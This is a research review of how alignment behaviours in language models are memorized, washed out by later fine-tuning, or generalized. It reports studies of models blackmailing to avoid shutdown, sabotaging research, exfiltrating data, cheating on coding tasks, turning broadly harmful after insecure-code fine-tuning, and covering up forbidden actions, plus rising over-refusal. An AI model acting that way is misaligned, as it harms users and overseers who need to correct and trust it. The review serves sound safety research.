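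Mislabeled pictures are easy to forget, which helps, but the networks also kept forgetting correctly labeled pictures that were unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. Exceptions to a shortcut are unusual in the same way. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 requests, a model that relies on wording and has memorized the 100 exceptions would probably forget those exceptions first, since the other 900 requests fit the wording rule.

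### Why some memorized text lasts

Language models retain some of what they memorize, even after further training. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models once on a batch of new text, then returned to the normal training data. The share of the batch's tokens that a model predicted correctly fell quickly at first, then leveled off. It leveled off higher in larger models, so the researchers concluded that larger models forget less. They also found that larger models memorize faster.

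Memory doesn't account for all of that level, though, because a model that had never seen the batch would still predict many of its tokens, and a larger model would predict more of them. Training on the batch several times before moving on raised the level, which is better evidence of lasting storage, although the increase was only around one percentage point.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, agree that larger models forget less but not that they memorize faster. They used a stricter measure, verbatim recall of the next 32 tokens in a training passage. To explain why some passages last, they broke down the effect of each part of a training update on the loss for a passage:

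$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert \Phi \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here u is that part of the update, which training subtracts from the parameters, and Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. If the cosine is negative, the update damages the model's memory of the passage, and if it is zero, the update changes the model without affecting that memory.

For memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, the cosine with updates from other text was negative during most of training. The model kept losing these passages and needed the repeats to restore them. For memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer, the cosine was close to zero, so training on other text mostly had little effect on them. However, the researchers selected passages that the final model could still recite, which excludes any rare passages it had memorized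 and then lost. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, includes examples of such losses. Its models could forget sensitive text that was inserted in only one phase of pretraining.

### Washing out a trained behavior

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether an alignment behavior survives later training on harmless data. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues released. Both were trained with SFT on responses in which a Claude model applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of prompts, but one was first midtrained on synthetic documents about that philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy measured the average rate of murder and exfiltration (copying information out without permission) in the agentic misalignment evaluation.

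The researchers then trained both versions on generic instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of its alignment gain, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. If the original model misbehaved in 42% of cases and alignment training had reduced this to 10%, those losses would raise the rate to about 38% for the SFT-only version and 22% for the midtrained one.

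This is a large difference, but it comes from one training run per version. The midtrained version also had more training on the philosophy, which might make the behavior last longer whether or not the model understood it better. The main comparison kept training the existing LoRA adapter, and in a separate test this eroded the behavior more than training a new adapter or the full model did.

### Why replay has to start early

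The alignment training lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the harmless training reversed the drop. The original Qwen scored about 70%, while the released version with SFT alone scored 46%. Much of the drop came from answers the model never finished, but it also did worse on the questions it completed.

De la Fuente and Conmy reduced this drawback with a form of replay. They mixed 2,956 of the model's own answers to unrelated, harmless prompts with 9,963 examples of the philosophy in the training data.

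| Training | Science questions correct | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Philosophy examples only | 48.0% | 1.8–2.7% |
| Philosophy examples and replay together | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Philosophy examples first, replay afterward | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Replay restored the science scores whether or not the researchers mixed it in from the start, but it preserved the alignment behavior only when they did. The last row comes from an older, separate run. The paper gives two murder rates for that run, 35.3% and 48%. With the higher rate, average misbehavior would be about 47%. Almost none of the gain survived under either figure.

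A short calculation suggests why the timing matters. Let π₀ be the original model and π_θ the model in training. When π₀ wrote the answers y to a prompt x, the average loss on them is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = H(\pi_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy H(π₀) is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by making the new model's predictions more like the original's. Replay therefore works like a KL penalty. When replay comes last, returning to the original model minimizes the loss, and no philosophy examples remain to offset this. Mixing in philosophy examples means the model has to fit both kinds, because returning to the original would raise the loss on the philosophy examples.

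Training on "harmless" data can therefore bring back misbehavior. The wash-out experiment also used Qwen's own answers, so it trained the model to resemble a version of itself without the alignment behavior. But those answers were to generic prompts and did not directly teach the model to misbehave as an agent. The misbehavior probably returned because the alignment training had changed parameters that the model also uses to produce ordinary answers.

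Capability depends on which model wrote the replayed answers. With replayed answers from Claude Sonnet, the model scored 38.9% on the science questions, compared with 71.7% with Qwen's answers in the same experiment. Misbehavior stayed below 2% with both. This was a single run, but it suggests that adding harmless examples is not enough to preserve capability if they come from a very different model.

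### The pull back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain wash-out by treating a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. Suppose D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As the new data grows, the theorem in the paper states that, up to constant factors,

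$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} \propto k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 30 million tokens of alignment data, k is 500,000, so the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 500,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiff spring (pretraining) much less than the weak one (alignment).

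The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets at once, but real models train on them in sequence. It also measures only the amount of alignment data, so it doesn't distinguish a stored response from a value that thousands of responses share.

The experimental results are more modest than the theorem. Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during SFT and trained them on each other's outputs. In all 27 comparisons, training a later model to imitate an earlier one produced a lower loss than the reverse, though the difference was sometimes less than 0.001. They interpret this as resistance to alignment, but it may just be easier for a model to return to a state it has already passed through. In another experiment, models trained on a larger number of safe responses became unsafe faster when they were then trained on unsafe ones, and the effect was stronger in larger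 models. But unsafe responses directly teach the opposite behavior, so this is not evidence about the effect of harmless data. Larger models may also just learn the unsafe behavior faster.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, predict that the variety of the alignment data also affects how long the behavior lasts. Each step of SFT lowers the probability of tokens that the model favors more than the training data does. In the simplest case of their theory, this pushes alignment in proportion to

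$$-\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde{\pi}_i^+)^2 + \pi^- \sum_j (\tilde{\pi}_j^-)^2$$

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and an unaligned response. The terms in the sums are the probabilities of each next token, given that the response will turn out aligned or unaligned. If a model responds safely 90% of the time and always starts those responses with the same token, the first term is −0.9. With ten equally likely first tokens, it is only −0.09.

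To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a fixed template to a variety of styles, and then on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied responses lost their safety faster. Varied responses reduced over-refusal in Kim and Kim's work, and this result suggests they may also help a behavior last. But a model can learn to vary the style of its refusals without changing how it judges requests, so a more durable refusal could still depend on alarming words in the request.

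### Safety lost to harmless fine-tuning

A very small amount of harmless data can undo refusal training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models with additional safety training initially gave no unsafe answers on a standard test. After five passes through 100 harmless Alpaca examples, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had trained on 256 safety examples gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests. A version that had trained on 10,000 safety examples did so for 59.6%. The first model's general knowledge suffered less, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, still fell from 66.5% to 52.5%.

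The researchers argue that the models still recognized harm but no longer connected that recognition to refusing. Partial predictions from intermediate layers support this claim, because refusal words still gained probability in the later layers even though compliant words overtook them. Copying over the safe model's internal state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words, but this is weak evidence, since that state almost completely determines the next token.

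Starting the response with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in a base model with no safety training, so the drop doesn't show that safety training survived. Ten safety examples were enough to eliminate unsafe answers again, which suggests that the models had kept something useful, possibly a pretrained ability to recognize harm.

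Restricting the later training helped reduce unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning to LoRA and ASAM, which favors parameter values where small changes have little effect on the loss. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples.

| Later training | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% |
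| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Like Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens, these methods also protect shortcuts, and they became less effective as the amount of new data grew.

Replay can preserve safety too, if the answers come from the aligned model. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had models write harmful requests and respond to them, then replaced the unsafe responses with refusals. They made this material 10% of the data for fine-tuning on mathematics, medical questions and other tasks. By the calculation above, this material pulls a model toward its aligned version. The table compares the average share of harmful responses after fine-tuning with this material, with no safety data, and with each of two public datasets.

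| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

For OLMo 2, mixing in the original alignment data gave 0.60%, about the same as the self-generated data, but this model had little safety to lose. The corrected refusals also taught the models something new, so the method does more than prevent forgetting.

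The choice of safety examples matters most when there are few of them. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored harm from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread across categories of harm. With 1,000 examples, the difference nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.57 for random selection and 0.53 for the spread-out refusals.

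Later training also affects behaviors other than refusals. *CapTrack* (2026) found that after instruction fine-tuning in the legal domain, coverage of the content that responses should include fell by 14.1% in Llama models and 18.5% in Gemma models, but only 0.9% in Qwen models.

### Is a lasting behavior a general one?

Durability is not a reliable sign that a model has learned a value. The behavior that de la Fuente and Conmy removed with later training had already generalized from applying a philosophy in written responses to avoiding murder in agentic scenarios. Varma and colleagues' arithmetic networks likewise lost a perfectly general rule when trained further on a small part of the table. Eichin and colleagues' models, however, retained some rare passages without repetition, even though reciting them is rote behavior.

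How long a behavior lasts depends partly on whether the new data affects the parameters that produce it. Suppose a model refuses any request containing the word "kill". Further training on cooking questions would never penalize it for refusing to explain how to kill a frozen program, so the shortcut might last indefinitely. A model that refuses requests based on their likely harm could lose that behavior sooner if the new data changed how it starts its responses.

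A behavior can also disappear without being erased. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as they had originally, and then repeated the first training. Models that had more training toward the behavior the first time relearned it faster. Similarly, emergent misalignment largely disappeared after a few steps of harmless training and returned after a few steps of harmful training. So even very broad behavior can be easy to suppress, and we can't conclude that it is gone because a test doesn't detect it.

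To find out whether forgetting removes examples before values, researchers would have to track both during the same wash-out. They could measure how well the model recalls its training responses and whether it still handles the exceptions it trained on, as well as new ones. If stored examples disappear and the value remains, recall should fall while performance on new exceptions holds steady. If the model had only memorized the exceptions, it should start failing on the old ones and continue to fail on the new ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) uses a suitable method, which compares each test item before and after training and adjusts for guessing, so improvements on some items can't hide losses on others. De la Fuente and Conmy's wash-out curves track misbehavior and science scores, so they can show that the alignment gain disappeared but not whether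 the memorized examples went first.

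## Training on the reasons for a behavior

Deduplication, weight decay, capacity limits and forgetting all reduce what a model stores, but none of them indicates which of the rules that fit the examples is the intended one. The main alternative is to supply that information. Developers can write the reasons for a behavior into the example responses, or train the model on documents that explain the behavior before it trains on any examples. This gives the model more to learn and does not reduce memorization. It has produced some of the largest published improvements on tests unlike the training data, although it is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the improvements.

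### Declining with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehavior in three fictional scenarios that each give the model an unethical way to achieve a goal. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two give it a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

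The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude wrote the scenarios and responded to them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which it declined to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these responses lowered misbehavior only to 15%.

They then collected new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. They still trained the model only on responses that declined, but these contained more discussion of ethics. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The number of examples doesn't explain the improvement from 15% to 3%, because they got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons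 with 8,000 examples in each dataset.

Two published examples suggest what the instruction changed. In the example without the instruction, an AI that inspects ships' propellers has a chance to sabotage a rival system, and it spends most of its response on the rival's dangerous mistakes before declining. In the example with the instruction, an AI facing a similar temptation says that altering performance data would be falsification, and plans to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. A model trained on the first kind of response may learn most of the argument for sabotage along with the refusal.

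However, the instruction also told Claude what to do, including to be transparent and defer to humans. The 3% result therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from ethical reasoning and how much from a clearer policy.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

A low score after training on test-like scenarios is weak evidence of a learned value, so Kutasov and colleagues looked for training data that differed more from the test. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user is responsible for a power grid's security and asks whether automated defenses should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number because the people who run the grid should make that decision, and it suggests ways to speed up approval. Nothing threatens the AI, and it has no tools.

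| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model reasons about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in a separate automated audit, ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like data with ethical reasoning.

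Anthropic's released models follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often in situations very different from those scenarios than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. According to Kutasov and colleagues, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed in this evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on test-like scenarios, so a perfect score doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

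The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a procedure to measure its effect. To create the advice data, Claude drafted a user's request, revised it, and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Skipping the revision of the requests made little difference (2% misbehavior), but skipping the rewrite of the answers raised misbehavior to 19%, barely better than no training.

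The requests were the same kind of dilemma with or without the rewrite, so an unfamiliar format was not enough to make the training work. There is also no obvious reason why a model would memorize first drafts more readily than rewritten answers. The ablation shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but the rewrite could have changed the reasoning, recommendation, tone and length all at once, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

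The advice data is also closer to the test than its format suggests. The researchers began by describing the behavior that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and had Claude pick out the relevant principles from the constitution. The model still had to generalize, because the test required it to apply those principles in a new role and format.

### Tools and names as accidental cues

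Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. A model could fit that data by behaving well only in such conversations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) to some of the RL data. They left the users' messages unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them.

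Misbehavior in the test scenarios then fell somewhat faster during training. Like the random action names in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, the change varied something that had been constant in the training data. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the tools may not have caused the whole effect.

Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage cancer research in a test scenario when the scenario's AI was not called Claude, so some of its good behavior evidently depended on the name. The researchers suspect that without the name, the model continues the scenario as a dramatic story and draws on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in fiction.

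### Memorizing a constitution

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents before training them on conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution in the form of blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, not specifically about blackmail or situations like the test. Training on a large set of both kinds lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding more documents kept helping, up to about 350 million tokens.

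The researchers wanted the model to remember what the constitution says, which is close to the opposite of limiting memorization. They found that recall correlated with good behavior, which was some reassurance that the model would act on the text as well as recite it, but other checks were less encouraging.

In one check, they rewrote each document as a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was much smaller on open questions about values, where the answers were supposed to reflect the constitution.

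The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted after further training on high-quality answers and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can describe Claude's values without fully expressing them as its own. RL also widened the gap between knowledge and values, because it improved factual recall but not scores on the open questions.

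Still, models that had trained on the documents behaved better than the others when RL began, and they kept that advantage through RL. Memorizing the constitution did not guarantee that a model would follow it, but these experiments give no evidence that memorizing less of it would have helped. Wu and colleagues' models had to memorize facts before they could learn to use them in new ways, and the same may be true of a constitution.

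### Identical examples, different values

Li and colleagues call training on such documents "model spec midtraining". The name refers to the model specification, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Their cheese experiment, in which identical preferences led to two different values, shows the documents' effect most directly.

Both models had the same opportunity to memorize the cheese examples, so the difference in their values came from the documents. When examples support two values equally well, memorizing less of them cannot give a model information about which value its developers intended. The examples also contributed, since models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples generalized less well.

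Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. In their version of the evaluation, the AI can leak data or put an employee in danger to avoid being replaced. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were single-turn conversations, so the test differed from them in length, tool use and what the model stood to lose by behaving well.

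| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor examples alone did nearly as well as the combination. Documents followed by examples without written-out reasoning also did better than the baseline in the middle row.

With more examples, however, the baseline caught up. The researchers kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with reasoning to reach a given result. At the largest sizes, both methods brought misbehavior close to zero, so this test could no longer detect a difference. Because the baseline also supplied reasons, through the reasoning in its examples, the comparison is better evidence about how to supply reasons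 efficiently than about whether a model needs them.

A further experiment compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. It used three specifications that shared the same five rules. One had only those rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one used about the same amount of text to add narrower rules. Both additions reduced misbehavior, so part of the benefit of an explanation may be that it specifies the intended behavior in more detail, which extra rules can also do. But the explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the five rules alone to 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations.

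De la Fuente and Conmy retested two of the released Qwen3-32B models and found a less even improvement. The model trained on documents misbehaved less on average, at 4.3% compared with 12.3% for the other model. All of that gain came from the scenario about copying out information, where misbehavior fell from 20% to zero. In the scenario where the AI could let someone die, harmful choices rose from 4.7% to 8.7%, or about 12 more cases in 300. The comparison covered only one model of each kind, but it shows that a value can carry over to one situation and not another even when the average improves.

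### A controlled test with boxed answers

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested the effect of stating a reason for a behavior with no ethical content, which was putting the final answer in a box, as is common in mathematics. They wanted a model to do this for any question. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 150 math problems with worked solutions and boxed answers, all written by GPT-4.1, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts and technical problems. In some versions of the data, every response began with the same added sentence.

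| Sentence added to each training response | Non-math answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| States that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

Without an added sentence, the examples fit either of two rules, boxing every answer or boxing only answers to math problems, and the model mostly learned the narrower one. Stating the broader rule resolved the ambiguity, much as the documents about cheese did.

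The 62.5% result complicates this explanation because a sentence that doesn't mention boxes produced about three-fifths of the improvement. If de la Fuente and Conmy had compared only the first two rows, they might have credited the whole improvement to the content of the reason. Researchers who compare training with and without reasons could make the same mistake if adding the reasons also changes how responses begin.

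One possible cause is the fixed opening. If a model starts an answer about gifts with the same words as its math solutions, it may continue in the same style and end with a boxed answer. Kim and Kim found that a fixed polite opening made refusals spread in a similar way. But a fixed opening alone would not explain why some irrelevant sentences worked so much better than others. De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, though they suggest that the sentence about "a larger set of problems" may lead the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer.

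Two variations suggest that the content of the reason also matters. When the researchers removed the training loss on the boxed answer, so the model was not directly trained to produce the box, it still boxed 97.4% of non-math answers. Another Qwen model reached 95.6% when a paraphrase of the reason could appear anywhere in the first five sentences, so the reason doesn't have to be a fixed opening. A useful further test would combine an irrelevant sentence with the loss removed from the box. If boxing remained common, the stated rule would be less important than it appears.

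The "reason" in this experiment also only states the rule and doesn't explain why anyone would want boxed answers, so it is a weak stand-in for the ethical reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' data. The model probably memorized this sentence word for word, since it appeared in every response and training made ten passes over the data. In this case, memorization may have helped a behavior generalize to new subjects.

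A second experiment used a behavior closer to a value. It trained one Qwen model on each of two sets of answers to questions involving animals, which recommended the same actions for different reasons. For example, both sets advised moving a harmless spider outdoors, the first because the spider might be able to suffer and the second to avoid a mess. The model trained on the first set expressed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts. Training on the reason should have this effect, but only the first set expressed such concern, so the model may only have learned to repeat it. A stronger test would check whether the two models also recommend different actions when kindness to an animal is inconvenient.

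### Documents about AIs in general

Training on documents did not work as well for OpenAI. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose badly. The documents included the AIs' reasons. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

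The effect faded on tests less like the documents, and the remaining effect was often hard to explain as a learned value. In ordinary conversation, both copies trained on documents behaved at least as well as the copy trained without them. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best. If the models had adopted the values in the documents, the two sets of documents should have had opposite effects. The researchers suggest that both sets made alignment more salient to the model.

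OpenAI's results probably differ from Anthropic's partly because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues got their large improvement only when examples of good behavior followed the documents. If documents mainly influence what a model learns from later examples, they would have little effect on a model that never trains on such examples. This explanation is uncertain, because the conversations that followed Kutasov and colleagues' documents were mostly generic. The documents also differed in content, since OpenAI's were about various fictional AIs, while many of Anthropic's were about Claude and the constitution it was supposed to follow.

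### Rewarding beneficial traits

In a later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found much broader generalization by using RL. They replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with difficult conversations about subjects such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, based on one of 15 traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model wrote its own responses and received rewards for meeting the criteria, so it had no example responses to memorize.

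The researchers compared the trait-trained model with one trained for just as long on the usual data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete without cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Memorizing the health conversations or responding to medical wording would not explain that improvement.

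Another model trained on the full set of conversations but received rewards for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of for the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Both models trained on the same prompts and could have memorized them equally well, so the difference in what they learned came from the rewards.

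Some of the improvement may come from extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused. On 16 tests built from real user data, the average gain was 3.6 points, much less than the overall average, so the gains in actual use might be smaller too.

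The learned behavior was also harder to override. A prompt that asked for bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trait-trained model resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a model that had not yet gone through RL, but ordinary RL might have had the same effect.

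Many of the tests measured something close to a trained trait, but in a new situation. For example, a model rewarded for truthfulness about medicine should be less deceptive about code if it has learned to be truthful. Testing a learned value requires this overlap, but it also means that the results don't show how the model would handle a value that none of the 15 traits covers.

### Predicting which values carry over

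Training on one value can strengthen or weaken others, and developers would like to know which ones in advance. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, researchers trained models on 49 values from Claude's constitution, one at a time, and tested each model on 66 values. Let a be how consistently a model follows a second value before training on the first, and a′ how consistently it does so afterwards. The effect is then

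$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

An increase from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A drop from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Similarity between descriptions barely predicted G, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Persona vectors did better, at 0.45, though that still leaves most of the variation unpredicted. A persona vector is the average difference in a model's internal activations between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. How a model applies a value in particular cases is evidently a better predictor than how a constitution words it.

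Trying the training on a different model may predict its effects better than persona vectors do. An earlier and smaller study in the same project, *may research note* (2026), covered nine rules, such as not telling white lies. The effects of training correlated at about 0.32 with persona vectors and at about 0.63 with the effects measured in another model.

The same vectors helped predict how robust a model's values would be. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversations. Models whose six values had more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to those values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). A coherent set of values may therefore be easier to learn robustly, but the researchers did not test whether it leads to less memorization. The earlier note's next steps include studying how values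 carry over between settings, such as from conversations to work as an agent.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it comes seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, also from Anthropic. Both can be true, since a method can generalize much better than its predecessor on a few tests and still fail in many other situations. Claude models have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team, which studies how models work internally, now puts more effort into detecting such behavior and tracing its causes.

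## When the broader generalization is the harmful one

Harmful behavior can spread much further than its training data suggests, even though good behavior often generalizes less than developers hope. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

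This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model misbehaved 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

A model that had merely memorized the 6,000 responses would have been safer, because it would have repeated the flaws only when given one of those requests and otherwise behaved as before. A model that had learned to write insecure code in general would have been a danger mainly to programmers. GPT-4o learned something broader that fitted the same examples. Preventing memorization would still have left open whether the model learned the narrow lesson about insecure code or the broader one.

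The apparent reason for writing the code affected that choice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in two controls from the original experiment, models did not become broadly misaligned. One control trained them on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. In the second control, the code was still insecure, but writing it no longer implied ill will toward the user.

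### A character from pretraining

One explanation is that fine-tuning amplifies a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had grown most. Then they tested each one by steering, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes.

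The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, so amplifying that character lowers the training loss and also makes everything else the character would do more likely. Their experiments with RL fit this account. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also became broadly misaligned, although they had no example responses to memorize. Some mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

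Later work extends this to other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) by how strongly each pushed the model toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions. In a test with only nine prompts, restoring the original output of the top five heads cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 38.9%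 to 22.9% in the medical one.

### Harm that fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil character. They argue that the harm spreads from the training data to similar prompts, and that its reach is predictable before any fine-tuning takes place. For each test prompt x, they recorded the original model's activations h(x) at one layer. They then measured how far these were from μ, the average activations for the training prompts:

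$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 822 prompts for evilness. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, put them into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's average score with its distance. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the mean rank correlation was −0.73, which means answers became less evil with distance. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern doesn't arise simply because nearby prompts lead any model to give evil answers. But grouping removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance would predict a single answer less well. The researchers also reported the result for the layer where the correlation was strongest.

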